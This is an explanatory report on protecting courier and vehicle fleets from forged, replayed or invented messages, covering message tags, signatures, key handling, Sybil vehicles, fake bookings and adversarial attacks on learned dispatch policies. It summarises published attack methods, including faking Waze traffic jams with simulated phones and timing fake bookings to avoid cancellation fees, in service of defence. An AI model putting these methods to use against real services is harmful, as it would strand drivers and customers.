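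The cars in the model send their reports by IEEE 802.11p, a short-range radio standard for vehicles. By 14 December 2026, American road operators must switch from that technology to C-V2X, which derives from mobile phone networks, according to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025). A tag inside a car's report works over either radio technology or an ordinary mobile connection.

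### Building a protected report

Suppose van 21 and the dispatcher share a secret key that no other van has. The van assembles each report in five steps.

1. It writes its identity, so that the dispatcher knows which key to use.
2. It adds a counter, one higher than in its last report.
3. It adds the time.
4. It adds its position.
5. It computes a tag over all four fields with its secret key, and attaches it.

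In a compact format with a 32-byte tag, the report takes about 56 bytes. The dispatcher recomputes the tag from the four fields it received. If the result matches the tag in the report, the dispatcher checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted from van 21 and that the time is recent, for example within the past 30 seconds.

| Attack | What stops it | How the dispatcher notices |
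|---|---|---|
| Altering the position on the way | The tag | The recomputed tag doesn't match |
| Resending an old report | The counter | The number is not higher than the last one |
| Holding a report back and delivering it late | The time | The report is too old |
| Reporting as van 21 from another van | The identity and a separate key for each van | Van 21's key gives a different tag |

Each field depends on the tag, because without it an attacker could write in a higher counter or a later time. The dispatcher also has to check the tag before storing the counter. Otherwise, anyone could send a forged report with a very high counter, and the dispatcher would reject all of van 21's genuine reports afterwards.

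The time field is needed because a report that someone has held back still has a valid tag and an unused counter. Some networks allow long delays even without an attack. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) notes that MQTT, a messaging protocol common in connected devices, sets no strict limit on how late a message may arrive within a session. The van should not take the time from its satellite receiver alone, since counterfeit signals could then make all its genuine reports look too old or too new.

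The most widely used way to compute a tag is HMAC, the keyed-hash message authentication code. It uses a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short value that changes unpredictably if the message changes at all. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from NIST, give the formula:

T = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M)).

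M is the message, H is the hash function, and K₀ is the secret key, adjusted to a fixed length. The symbols ipad and opad are two fixed bit patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The van hashes the message together with one version of the key, then hashes the result with another version. The second hash prevents a forgery that some common hash functions would allow if the van hashed the key followed by the message only once. Someone who had seen one valid tag could add text to the end of the message and compute a valid tag for the longer version without knowing the key.

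Without the key, an attacker can only guess the tag. If the tag has λ bits, the chance that one of N different guesses is right is N/2^λ. With a 32-bit tag, the shortest that the draft permits, an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second would have about a 2% chance of succeeding within a day. With a 64-bit tag, the chance would be about one in 200 billion.

If a system shortens its tags, the draft requires it to stop using a key after a set number of failed checks. An attacker could exploit this rule by sending bad tags until the dispatcher stops accepting van 21's key. Using full tags avoids the problem, because the rule applies only to shortened ones.

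Orders to the vans need the same protection as reports from them, since a forged order can send a loaded van to a thief. Each van and the dispatcher should use a different key for each direction, so that an attacker can't send a van's own message back to it and have the van accept it as the dispatcher's.

These measures do not prevent an attacker from blocking reports. But the dispatcher can detect missing reports from gaps in the counter, and it can treat a van's position as unknown after a minute without a valid report.

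### Why encryption alone does not prevent alteration

Encryption hides a van's position from a thief who intercepts the report, but it does not necessarily stop anyone from changing the report. Many ciphers use a secret stream of random-looking bits and flip each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. The receiver applies the same stream to flip those bits back. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted message in transit, the same bit is wrong after decryption.

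In Samaddar and Easwaran's example, a longitude changes from 84.24 to 80.24. This takes only one bit flip, because the usual text encoding represents 4 as 00110100 and 0 as 00110000. An attacker who knows where the longitude appears in the report can make this change without having the key or being able to read the message.

Authenticated encryption encrypts a message and computes a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering, all in one operation. A van's identity and message counter can stay readable so that the dispatcher can find the right key, while the tag covers them along with the encrypted position. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic, allows only ciphers of this kind.

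A fleet can therefore get much of this protection by sending its messages over TLS, which suits the way many warehouse robots communicate. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023) describes VDA 5050, a German standard interface through which one control system can direct up to a few thousand robots from different manufacturers. The robots and the control system exchange messages over MQTT, in which a server called a broker receives each message and forwards it to the subscribers to its topic. The German car industry association VDA (2026) released version 3.0 of the standard in April.

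TLS protects the connection to the broker, but the operator must still decide who may publish what. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) treats connection security and publishing permissions as separate mechanisms. A vehicle can log in over TLS with a password or a certificate, and a certificate ties the connection more strongly to that vehicle. If the broker's permissions are too loose, an authenticated vehicle could still publish positions under another vehicle's topic. The broker also decrypts messages before passing them on, so an intruder there could alter them. An authentication tag that the vehicle adds to each report lets the dispatcher detect such changes.

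The delay added by TLS encryption is small for most dispatch purposes. *Atlas* (2026) measured MQTT messages on three small devices with and without TLS. With TLS, average delays rose from 27.7 to 44.3 milliseconds on one device, from 29.3 to 39.5 on another, and from 56.5 to 80.8 on the slowest. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 30 centimetres in 24 milliseconds, the largest of these increases.

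### When to use signatures instead of shared keys

A tag made with a shared key does not show which of the two parties made it. If a driver denies having been at an address, a valid tag is weak evidence in court, because the company has the same key and could have made the tag itself. Sönmez Turan and Brandão contrast this with digital signatures. The van signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The company can therefore use signed reports as evidence, for instance in an audit log that links each record to the one before. An intruder who copies the dispatcher's files cannot forge signed reports, because those files contain only public keys.

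Signatures are also the practical choice when many receivers must check the same message. A car that broadcasts its position to warn others of a collision cannot share a separate secret key with every car it might meet. If all cars shared one key, any of them could impersonate any other. Each car instead sends its public key in a certificate, signed by a trusted authority, that states what the holder of that key may send.

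IEEE 1609.2 is the main American standard for securing messages that vehicles broadcast. IEEE lists a 2025 edition, and a 2026 edition of the companion standard on managing certificates. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard works. Cars send a safety message ten times a second and sign each one. Each message has 39 bytes of data on position and movement, 28 bytes of formatting and a 64-byte signature. Every fifth message also contains the full certificate, which brings it to 301 bytes. The other four contain an 8-byte reference to the certificate instead and are 139 bytes each.

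A permanent certificate would let anyone with a radio follow a car around the city. Each car therefore holds a pool of certificates under different pseudonyms and switches between them. This protects drivers' privacy, but it also gives a car that sends false data several valid identities at once.

The signatures in this standard will have to change, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge them, and cars sold today may stay on the road for 15 years. Replacements exist but are much larger. Abrar and colleagues calculated that a message with a certificate would grow to 1,735 bytes with the Falcon-512 method, 3,904 with Dilithium-2 and 8,060 with SPHINCS+. The current American radio profile allows at most 2,481 bytes, so only Falcon-512 fits of the three.

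They then simulated traffic at a junction and measured how many messages reached a roadside receiver. With a clear line of sight, today's signatures delivered the required 90% of messages at up to 30 vehicles per kilometre, but Falcon-512 did so only at the lowest density, 10 per kilometre. When buildings blocked the signal, neither reached 90%. Falcon-512's average delay was still only about 52 milliseconds, so the bottleneck was space on the radio channel, not computing time. The simulation left out retransmissions, which the standard permits and might have improved the results.

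*A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) proposes replacing the signature and public key with a fixed-length proof to avoid the size problem. On a laptop, creating the proof took 18 to 23 milliseconds and checking it took about 2, which fits within the 100 milliseconds between messages.

The courier company can mostly ignore this difficulty. Its vans report to one server over a mobile network, where even 1,735 bytes every 10 seconds would be a minor load. The known quantum attack on today's signatures doesn't work against HMAC. Shared keys are a sensible default for routine position reports, and signatures are better suited to messages that may later serve as evidence, such as proof of delivery.

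### Issuing, storing and cancelling keys

Each van needs its own key, because a thief who extracted a shared key from one van could forge reports from all 30. In the rental fleet, the server keeps a table of every car's identity and key, and Samaddar and Easwaran assume that attackers cannot reach the keys. In practice, such a table is an obvious target, because anyone who copies it can impersonate any car. The dispatcher can keep its keys in a hardware security module, a device that computes tags on request but does not release the keys. A secure chip can protect the key in a van or phone in the same way.

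The safest place to issue a key is the depot, where a technician can see that the device is in the van it is being registered to. For signatures, the device's chip generates the key pair, and only the public key leaves the chip. The company also has to check that each van is real, since a fraudster who registers ten invented vans would otherwise receive ten valid keys.

Issuing keys can take too long when a vehicle is already on the road. *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* (2026) tested a quantum-resistant scheme for vehicles, in which preparing and certifying a vehicle's keys took from 3 seconds for a single signing key to 19.7 seconds for a pool of 100. Such delays are acceptable overnight, but not while a car is waiting to send a collision warning.

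The software that creates the keys must be trustworthy too. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a 2025 demonstration in which a manipulated version of a standard robotics tool secretly sent out the keys as it created them. An attacker could then impersonate robots on the network even though all its security functions were switched on.

Someone who finds a driver's lost phone may be able to send reports as that van by using the app, without extracting the key. The company can cancel the key as soon as the driver reports the loss, because only its own server checks the tags. At the earlier estimate of three blocked requests an hour for a van sending false reports, a phone reported missing after four hours could result in 12 blocked requests. Asking the driver to unlock the app at the start of each job would shorten the time the finder could use it.

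Cancelling a key may not end a connection that is already open, and an MQTT session can outlast the TLS connection beneath it, so the company must close both. Cancellation is slower between vehicles because every car has to receive an updated list of revoked certificates. Certificates that expire after a few days limit the harm in the meantime.

### Robots and the networks inside vehicles

Many robots run on ROS 2, software for passing data between a robot's programs and between robots. Its security extension, Secure ROS 2, gives each participant a certificate, restricts which topics each participant may read or publish, and encrypts the messages. Operators have to switch the extension on and manage the certificates.

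The extra work per message matters most for control loops, which run 100 to 1,000 times a second on walking robots. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) tested the same underlying security functions on medical data. These functions noticeably delayed small messages because each message requires a fixed amount of extra work. When the system sent many small messages together, protected transmission was almost as fast as unprotected transmission. A warehouse could group routine status reports this way, but it would need to send emergency stop commands immediately.

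Inside a vehicle, the steering, brakes and sensors exchange short messages over shared wiring, usually a CAN bus. The original CAN design cannot verify who sent a message, so any unit on the bus can imitate another. The newer protocols MACsec and CANsec add encryption, authentication tags and message numbers, which stop outsiders from altering or replaying messages. But *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) explains that these protocols do not prove which unit sent a message addressed to several receivers. All units in the group share a key, so a compromised radio could pose as the wheel-speed sensor.

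Another approach is to restrict what each unit can send. *CAN Disabler* (2026) describes a filter built into the hardware that connects a unit to the bus. It lets through only messages on an approved list and limits how often the unit may send them, adding at most 6.25 microseconds of delay. The filter would stop the radio from sending wheel speeds, but not a compromised wheel-speed sensor from sending false ones.

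### Genuine messages with false contents

A valid authentication tag proves which key produced a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. A vehicle can send a validly tagged message containing false data from counterfeit satellite signals or from one of its own components.

In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) used a NASA simulator to show how this could happen on a small satellite. Small satellites contain parts from many suppliers, and operators often cannot inspect the software inside them. They built a component that appeared to do an ordinary job and stayed inactive during testing. Later it switched off the star tracker, the sensor that determines which way the satellite is pointing, and sent false readings in its place once a second.

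The satellite's internal bus identified the sender only by a number in each message, and the implant used the star tracker's number. The false readings had the right format and timing, so the ground software displayed them as normal. The ground logs recorded them as star tracker data and contained no trace of the internal command that switched off the real sensor, so investigators could not have reconstructed the attack from the logs. Encrypting and authenticating the radio link to Earth would not have helped, because the satellite's own radio transmitted the false readings.

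A separate key for each component would have stopped this implant, which had no access to the star tracker's key, but would not have helped if the star tracker's supplier had been dishonest. The experiment assumed an attacker with inside access to the supply chain and detailed knowledge of the satellite's messages, and the team did not test it on real flight hardware.

Authentication inside a machine can also fail to protect data that is changed before the security functions process it. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on a physical robot arm running Secure ROS 2. They assumed that the operator had installed a compromised third-party software package that could make such changes. In all 100 trials, the arm carried out unauthorised movements while the operator's screen showed the intended task. Secure ROS 2 authenticated and encrypted the false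 data as usual, and the attackers needed neither the robot's keys nor administrator rights. Four statistical detectors, trained or designed to recognise real arm movements, missed between 87% and 100% of the attacks.

Shen and colleagues propose keeping the signing key in a secure chip at the sensor, which would sign each measurement, together with a counter, before any other software could handle it. In the courier fleet, the receiver would sign its own positions, so a modified phone app could not replace them. The receiver would still sign a position calculated from counterfeit satellite signals, and if a thief moved it from van 21 to another vehicle, it would sign that vehicle's position instead.

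## Screening out vehicles and customers that do not exist

A valid key doesn't show that an account belongs to a real van, or that a customer has a parcel to send. A dispatcher that receives well-formed messages from fake vans and customers can work as designed and still send real vans to the wrong places.

Fake vans can hide a shortage, just as false positions can. If the dispatcher counts four vans in a district but two exist only as accounts, it sends no more vans, and customers there wait. A fake van that accepts jobs does more harm than the slow drivers in the fleet stability bounds, because it never finishes a job. In a navigation app, fake vehicles can also make a road look congested, so the app directs real drivers around a jam that does not exist.

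Invented customers draw vans away from real ones. Suppose each fake booking makes a courier van spend five minutes driving and five minutes waiting, and the fleet has 240 spare van-minutes an hour. Then 24 fake bookings an hour would use up all the spare time. Fake requests can also mislead drivers when no vehicle is sent to collect anyone. *PRADA* (2024) describes how invented users can request routes from a navigation service, which then redistributes real drivers to make room for traffic that never appears.

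*A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection in Ride Hailing* (2025) describes a form of collusion fraud in which a driver makes fake bookings through a second account or an accomplice, accepts them and carries nobody, to reach a bonus target. If a booking goes to another driver, the colluders cancel it, but that driver may already have set off.

### Two crowds of taxis

On the morning of 1 September 2022, drivers for Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, received a burst of orders to the same part of western Moscow. Their cars jammed the roads around Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main route into the centre. Vice's *Hackers Create Traffic Jam in Moscow by Ordering Dozens of Taxis* called it one of the first known cases of attackers using a taxi app to cause chaos on the roads. According to Newsweek, the company said "several dozen drivers" had received bulk orders, but Holroyd's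 *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow* reported hundreds.

Accounts of how long it lasted differ too. Yandex promised to settle compensation for drivers who had been stuck for at least 40 minutes and, according to Carscoops, claimed it cleared up the problem in about an hour. Holroyd, citing Forbes, says the jam lasted more than two hours. Some of the difference may come from measuring different things, since traffic takes time to clear after the false orders stop, but Yandex also had a reason to play the attack down.

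Holroyd reports that the hacker group Anonymous claimed responsibility. Yandex said it had fixed a technical vulnerability and improved its algorithm for detecting such attacks. These statements do not establish whether the orders came from many invented customers or from a flaw that let one intruder place them all.

In July 2025, software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people at dusk on a long dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a driverless Waymo taxi at once as a prank. The customers were real, but according to Walz, whose account is reported in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), nobody got in and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee and eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning. Waymo did not respond to questions for *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (Hong, 2026),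 so these details rest mainly on Walz's word.

The Waymo pranksters paid $250 in fees and took up about 500 vehicle-minutes of waiting, plus the driving. Absorbing a loss of that size would take more than two hours of the courier fleet's spare time. Neither an identity check nor proof of presence would have helped Waymo, because the people were who they claimed to be and were standing at the pickup point. In Moscow, checking whether customers were waiting could have exposed the false orders before dozens of taxis arrived.

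### Experiments with invented drivers

The first experiments with invented vehicles targeted Waze, a navigation app that infers traffic speeds from its users' phones. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014) ran the app on 15 simulated phones that reported driving around the Technion campus in Haifa. Waze displayed a traffic jam moving at 8 kilometres an hour and changed its recommended route to one that took four minutes instead of three. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the simulated drivers stopped. The researchers saw no sign that Waze tried to distinguish simulated drivers from real ones.

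A year later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, used a single simulated vehicle to create a false traffic jam in Waze on roads with no other Waze users. They worked mostly in the early morning on rural roads in Texas, then repeated the test on 18 roads in five other states and British Columbia.

On a busier road, the app must combine conflicting reports. From experiments with one slow and one fast group of simulated cars, the team inferred this formula for the displayed speed:

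S = (N₁·S₁ + N₂·S̄) / (N₁ + N₂).

N₁ and S₁ are the size and speed of the larger group, N₂ is the size of the smaller group, and S̄ is the average speed of all the cars. If three cars report 10 miles an hour and two report 65, the plain average is 32, but the formula gives about 19. Giving the majority extra weight protects the map against one faulty phone, but it also favours whoever controls the most accounts, and the team could register 1,000 in a day with a simple script. In a 50-minute test, the map kept showing a jam when three simulated cars moved slowly and two passed at high speed.

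Both studies describe Waze as it was more than a decade ago, so their numbers are weak evidence about today's app. Any service that counts each account as a vehicle still has the same weakness.

### Experiments with invented customers

Fake bookings can empty one district of taxis while filling another. Yuan, Thai and Bayen (2016), in *ZUbers against ZLyfts Apocalypse*, analysed this with a queueing model. The same researchers set out its basic form in *Price of Anarchy of Mobility-as-a-Service Rivalry* (2015). Customers arrive at a station at a known average rate, and each takes a car to another station if one is waiting. If there is none, the customer gives up. In the long run, the chance of finding a car at station i is proportional to

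πᵢ / μᵢ,

where πᵢ is the rate at which cars arrive and μᵢ is the rate at which customers come to take them.

If two districts each have one real customer a minute who rides to the other, both are equally likely to have a car waiting. An attacker then adds one fake reservation a minute that pulls a car from the first district to the second. Cars still arrive in the two districts at equal rates, because every car that leaves one goes to the other. But the request rate μ has doubled in the first district, so that district is half as likely as the second to have a car waiting.

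The attacker in the 2016 study controls part of the fleet through fake reservations and uses an optimisation program to decide where to place them. The program could empty any chosen area of taxis, which the team demonstrated by mapping shortages in Manhattan that formed the "Cal" logo. A cost-benefit analysis using data from 75 million New York taxi trips showed diminishing returns for the attacker. The team estimated that raising the cost of an attack above $15 could protect the city's services. This figure presumably applies to each fake reservation, since a total cost of $15 would deter few attackers.

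In *Passenger spoofing attack for artificial Intelligence-based Mobility-as-a-Service*, Chu and Guo (2023) studied an attack on a learned coordinator that plans journeys according to each passenger's preferences and past experience. The attacker, also a learning program, submits requests with false passenger information, observes the results, and learns which falsehoods win priority and do the most damage. In simulations with New York data, the attack cut the service's profit by about 70%.

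In a longer study, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning-based passenger spoofing attack on Mobility-as-a-Service*, Chu and Guo (2024) strengthened the attack by training several attackers together and accounting for the locations of attackers and passengers. The attack reduced profit by up to 70% and passenger satisfaction by up to 50% on New York and synthetic data. It worked only within about two nodes of the origin or destination on the network map. An outsider would not normally see a company's profit or satisfaction scores, so training such an attack against a live service would be harder than in simulation.

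An attacker may be able to make fake bookings without paying. *Adversarial booking attack for autonomous on-demand mobility services* (Lei and Ukkusuri, 2024) models an attacker who controls compromised accounts and cancels each request after three minutes, just before the assumed cancellation fee applies. This attacker also knows where the vacant vehicles are, how often the service matches them to passengers, and roughly how it scores each pair.

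Lei and Ukkusuri used New York trip records and a traffic simulator to simulate 30-minute attacks on three working days in April 2023. They compared three kinds of fake request: those placed at random, those chosen to reduce successful matches, and those chosen both to reduce matches and to draw traffic into a congested area. Requests chosen only to reduce matches did the most harm in most cases, but those that also drew in traffic could be worse when congestion was particularly heavy, as in the evening. They conclude that even a limited number of accounts could significantly reduce service, and that publishing the live positions of vacant vehicles is a serious risk. A courier company can easily reduce that risk by showing customers an estimated arrival time instead of a map of free vans.

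### Deposits and identity checks

A deposit makes fake bookings cost money. Using up the courier fleet's spare time would take 24 fake bookings an hour, which would cost the attacker $120 an hour with a $5 deposit or $360 with a $15 deposit. Either amount might deter a casual attacker, but a rival firm could afford it, and 50 people in San Francisco paid $5 each for an evening's entertainment. A deposit also wouldn't deter a thief using stolen payment cards, who wouldn't be spending their own money.

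The point at which the customer loses the deposit matters as much as the amount. If cancellation is free for three minutes, Lei and Ukkusuri's attacker pays nothing, however large the deposit is. The company could keep part of the deposit as soon as a van sets off, but then an honest customer who mistypes an address pays too. Charging only after a second cancellation on the same day would spare most honest customers.

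Identity checks make accounts harder to obtain. Ben Sinai and colleagues recommended verifying each user's phone number, so that every false account would need a working number. The later Waze study showed that attackers could avoid this check by using disposable numbers or older versions of the app's interface. Verification at registration also cannot stop someone from taking over a genuine customer or carrier account.

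The courier company can rely on the inspection at the depot when it issues keys to check its 30 van accounts. A similar check is impractical for thousands of customers, most of whom would resent having to show a passport to send a parcel.

Checking that customers exist creates considerable privacy risks. A dispatcher already has records of where customers live and when they are away, and verifying identities attaches names to those records. Chu and colleagues list profiling, inferring facts that users never disclosed, and exposure to third parties among the privacy risks of such platforms. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Meduza* (2023) gives an example involving Yandex, whose leaked emails described all its databases as located in Russia, with no separation between Russian and foreign operations, and instructed support staff to avoid telling customers where the data centres were.

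Cryptography can hide some of this information from the service, but such schemes have a mixed record. *Cryptanalysis of a Privacy-Preserving Ride-Hailing Service from NSS 2022* (2025) broke one by combining data from several drivers who answered the same request, although its designers had added features to prevent this. More simply, the courier company can have a payment provider verify the customer, and can store only the result.

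### Rate limits

Lei and Ukkusuri gave their simulated service two rules: an account can have only one open request, and it must wait five minutes after cancelling before it can make another. Each request occupies a vehicle for three minutes, so an account can occupy one for three minutes in every eight. The courier fleet has 4 van-minutes to spare each minute, so 4 / (3/8), or about 11 accounts, would use up all its spare time, and a longer wait would raise the number of accounts needed.

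| Wait after a cancellation | Accounts needed to use up the spare time |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 44 |
| 60 minutes | 84 |

These figures leave out the time a van needs to get back to a useful place, so the true numbers are lower. An attacker who can register 1,000 accounts a day would get around the limits in any row of the table, so rate limits work only when combined with a cost for each account. The limits also affect honest users. A customer who cancels to correct an address can't wait an hour to book again, and an office that sends 20 parcels every afternoon needs more than one open request. The company could let customers edit an existing booking without penalty and give established business accounts a higher limit.

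### Limits on orders from one place

Both the Moscow attack and the San Francisco prank concentrated orders in one place, which limits on individual accounts cannot detect. A dispatcher can instead count recent bookings by neighbourhood. Suppose the courier fleet's 120 requests an hour come evenly from 40 neighbourhoods, so each produces an average of 0.5 in ten minutes. If customers book independently, the probability of k bookings in that time follows the Poisson distribution:

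P(k) = e^(−0.5) · 0.5ᵏ / k!

The probability of five or more bookings in one neighbourhood in a ten-minute period is about 0.00017. A ten-hour day contains 2,400 combinations of neighbourhood and ten-minute period, so an alarm set at five bookings would go off by chance about twice in five days. An alarm set at four would go off by chance about four times a day.

Real customers do not book independently of one another when a trade fair closes or a concert ends. Walz compared the prank to the end of a big concert. Crowds of real customers can also cause trouble. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo im home autonomous taxis had a buggy July 4th* describes robotaxis holding up traffic for blocks on the holiday, and some had to be towed after their batteries ran down. Waymo said that unplanned road closures had contributed. Event calendars and road closure notices would let a human dispatcher raise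 the limit in advance for foreseeable crowds.

Shutting off a neighbourhood, as Waymo did, stops the attack but also denies service to everyone who lives there. A gentler rule is to send vans in small groups. When 50 bookings arrive from one street, the courier dispatcher sends five vans and holds the other bookings. If the drivers collect parcels, it sends vans for the rest. Fifty fake bookings would then waste about 50 van-minutes instead of 500, while honest customers at a trade fair would wait perhaps five minutes longer. The rule would also work against a prank like Walz's, because even pranksters who are present in person don't hand over parcels.

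The company also needs a rule for refusing a single suspicious booking. Refusing an honest customer loses one delivery. Accepting a fake booking when the fleet is full loses 10 van-minutes, or 10/13 of a delivery. If p is the probability that the booking is fake, refusal makes sense when

p · (10/13) > 1 − p,

which means when p exceeds about 57%. In a quiet hour, a fake booking mostly wastes time that the van would have spent standing still, so the threshold should be much higher. It should also be higher if refused customers tend not to come back. Asking a doubtful customer to confirm by phone costs far less than a refusal and is reasonable at a lower probability.

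### Proof that someone is there

Several defences exploit the fact that an invented vehicle has no physical presence. Ben Sinai and colleagues proposed comparing a phone's reported position with the location of the mobile antenna that carries its signal. An attacker would then need many SIM cards and the equipment to run them near the target. The check is coarse, because one antenna may serve many streets, and it requires the mobile operator's cooperation. It also fails against real phones carried outside vehicles. The German artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a traffic jam by wheeling 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart.

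Wang and colleagues designed a defence for Waze that uses nearby phones as witnesses. Two phones that are close together can create an authenticated record of their meeting. Over time, these records link the phones into a large network, which the service anchors at a few trusted locations. An attacker can record any number of meetings between invented vehicles, but can connect them to the rest of the network only through real phones that the attacker carries around.

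Suppose an attacker has two real phones, linked to ten other drivers by past encounters, and 1,000 invented vehicles linked to those phones. Removing the ten links to other drivers would separate the phones and invented vehicles from everyone else. Software that looks for tightly connected groups with few outside links can find such a cluster, however plausible each vehicle looks by itself. Wang and colleagues tested this method in large-scale simulations.

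An honest driver who works alone on the edge of the city also has few links, so the method needs other evidence before it excludes anyone. The method also creates a privacy problem, because its records show who was near whom. The courier company's vans meet at the depot every morning, so each gets a trustworthy link at no extra cost. Customers rarely meet one another, and someone who books a collection from a relative's house is not at the pickup point. A code that the driver scans at the door can confirm such a collection, but only after the van has made the journey.

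### Tracing accounts to a common source

Blocking one false identity achieves little if the attacker has many more, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-TraceGuard*, tried to trace false identities back to the device that created them. They studied the safety messages that vehicles broadcast to one another under pseudonyms, which a vehicle may legitimately change. The attacker they assume has valid certificates and can falsify position, speed and acceleration, so authentication alone does not help.

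The detector first groups incoming messages by behaviour and filters out ordinary traffic. It then builds a graph of how the remaining identities relate to one another and change over time. A graph neural network, which learns from both records and the links between them, classifies each identity as a normal vehicle, an invented vehicle or the source of the attack. The detector outperformed earlier methods across four kinds of Sybil attack when 70% to 95% of the data had no labels showing which vehicles were false. Working with few labels matters because a company seldom learns for certain which of its past users were invented.

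The system identifies the responsible radio unit without revealing the driver's name, which intrudes less on privacy than an identity check. A courier dispatcher would need different links, such as a shared phone, payment card or pickup address, but honest people can share these too. Twenty employees who book from the same office with the same company card could look much like one attacker with 20 accounts, so the courier company should check the detector's findings against completed deliveries before blocking a group.

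### Trust scores

A trust score lets a dispatcher respond gradually as evidence accumulates. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, designed one for a junction without traffic lights, where a coordinator tells self-driving vehicles when to cross. The coordinator checks whether each vehicle moves in a physically possible way and obeys the junction's rules, and whether the vehicles that should be able to see it do report seeing it. The score is

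τ = R / (R + P + h),

where R is the total of good evidence, P is the total of bad evidence, and h is a constant that keeps a newcomer's score low at first. Both totals fade with time, and bad evidence counts for much more than good. In simulations of Sybil attacks, the scheme kept the real vehicles from colliding and reduced traffic jams.

Suppose a courier system adds 1 to R for every completed job and 10 to P for every failed check, reduces both totals by 5% at each job, and sets h to 2. A reliable van's R settles at 20, giving a score of 20/22, or 0.91. One failed check lowers the score to 19/31, or 0.61, and the van needs 75 good jobs to get back to 0.9. At 40 jobs a day, a driver who failed the check only because of a bad satellite signal would be under suspicion for nearly two days. A new driver would need 45 jobs to reach 0.9.

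Patient attackers can also earn trust. Ben Sinai and colleagues raised the standing of their simulated Waze drivers just by having them drive around the campus for several hours. A dishonest driver and a fake customer could likewise earn trust by confirming each other's deliveries. Ahmad and colleagues limit such mutual support by weighting evidence that involves another vehicle according to that vehicle's score. If the courier company did the same with customers, a van that served only accounts with a score of 0.1 would never raise its own score above 0.5.

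A system need not exclude a vehicle with a low score. At the junction, a vehicle keeps a safe distance from a doubtful vehicle ahead, in case it is real, and also from the nearest trusted vehicle beyond it. The courier dispatcher could likewise give a low-scoring van ordinary parcels but no valuable loads, and not count it when deciding whether a district has enough vans.

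## Training and limiting a dispatch policy so that it tolerates false inputs

Some false data, such as a very slow drift or a lie from a driver with a high trust score, will pass every check. The remaining defence is a dispatch rule that performs almost as well when a few of its inputs are wrong.

### A doubtful van and a reliable one

Van A reports a position 4 minutes from a customer but is really 12 minutes away. Van B is 7 minutes away. A rule that always sends the van that appears nearest picks A, so the customer waits 5 minutes longer than necessary.

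Suppose the dispatcher also knows how wrong each report could be. Nobody has verified A's position, so it could be off by 9 minutes. B's driver has just scanned a parcel at a customer's door, so B's position could be off by only 1 minute. At worst, A is 13 minutes away (4 + 9) and B is 8 (7 + 1), so a rule that compares worst cases picks B.

When A's report is true, the same caution adds 3 minutes, because the customer waits 7 minutes instead of 4. If p is the probability that A's report is false in this way, A takes 4 + 8p minutes on average, so B is better only when p exceeds 3/8, or 37.5%. Few fleets have that many false reports. The cautious rule therefore usually adds a short delay and occasionally prevents a longer one. The courier fleet can absorb 2 extra minutes per job on average, so it could accept this 3-minute delay on at most two-thirds of its jobs.

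Verifying A's position is better than avoiding A. If a scan reduces A's possible error to 1 minute, its worst case falls to 5 minutes and the dispatcher can safely send it. An attacker can also exploit the rule by jamming B's receiver. If this raises B's possible error to 9 minutes, B's worst case becomes 16 minutes and the dispatcher switches back to A.

### Why learned policies need extra care

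When a dispatch system chooses between two vans for one customer, it is easy to calculate how far an input must be falsified to change the choice. But a learned policy may use hundreds of inputs, and small changes that no engineer would think to test can change its decision.

In an early demonstration, *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) attacked a learned policy that helps decide when a single electric delivery van should run a fuel engine to recharge its battery. The policy reads seven numbers, including distance travelled, battery charge and position, and adjusts its estimate of how long the trip will be. In simulations based on 52 recorded trips, small changes to these numbers did far more harm than random noise of the same size. On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, the attack made the van burn 2.65 litres.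 On a 50-mile trip, shifting each number by 2% of its range made the policy lower its estimate when it should have raised it.

An attacker without access to the policy's internals could query it 14 times per decision and do almost as well as one with full access. Attacks designed on a separately trained policy often worked too.

Learned schedulers usually cope well with random errors, but this can give false confidence about deliberate ones. In *BOLT* (2026), random errors of up to 30% in task durations and transport times lengthened learned factory schedules by only 1.7% to 2.5%. A learned vehicle-routing method in *Learning Constraints-Based Adaptive Hypergraph Neural Networks for Solving Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) performed 3.42% to 6.38% worse when demand figures were noisy. A conventional solver was less sensitive because it could repair its routes. *Adversarial Instance Generation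 and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a deliberate attack that adds stops where they most widen the gap between the learned route and the best possible one, as a well-placed fake booking would.

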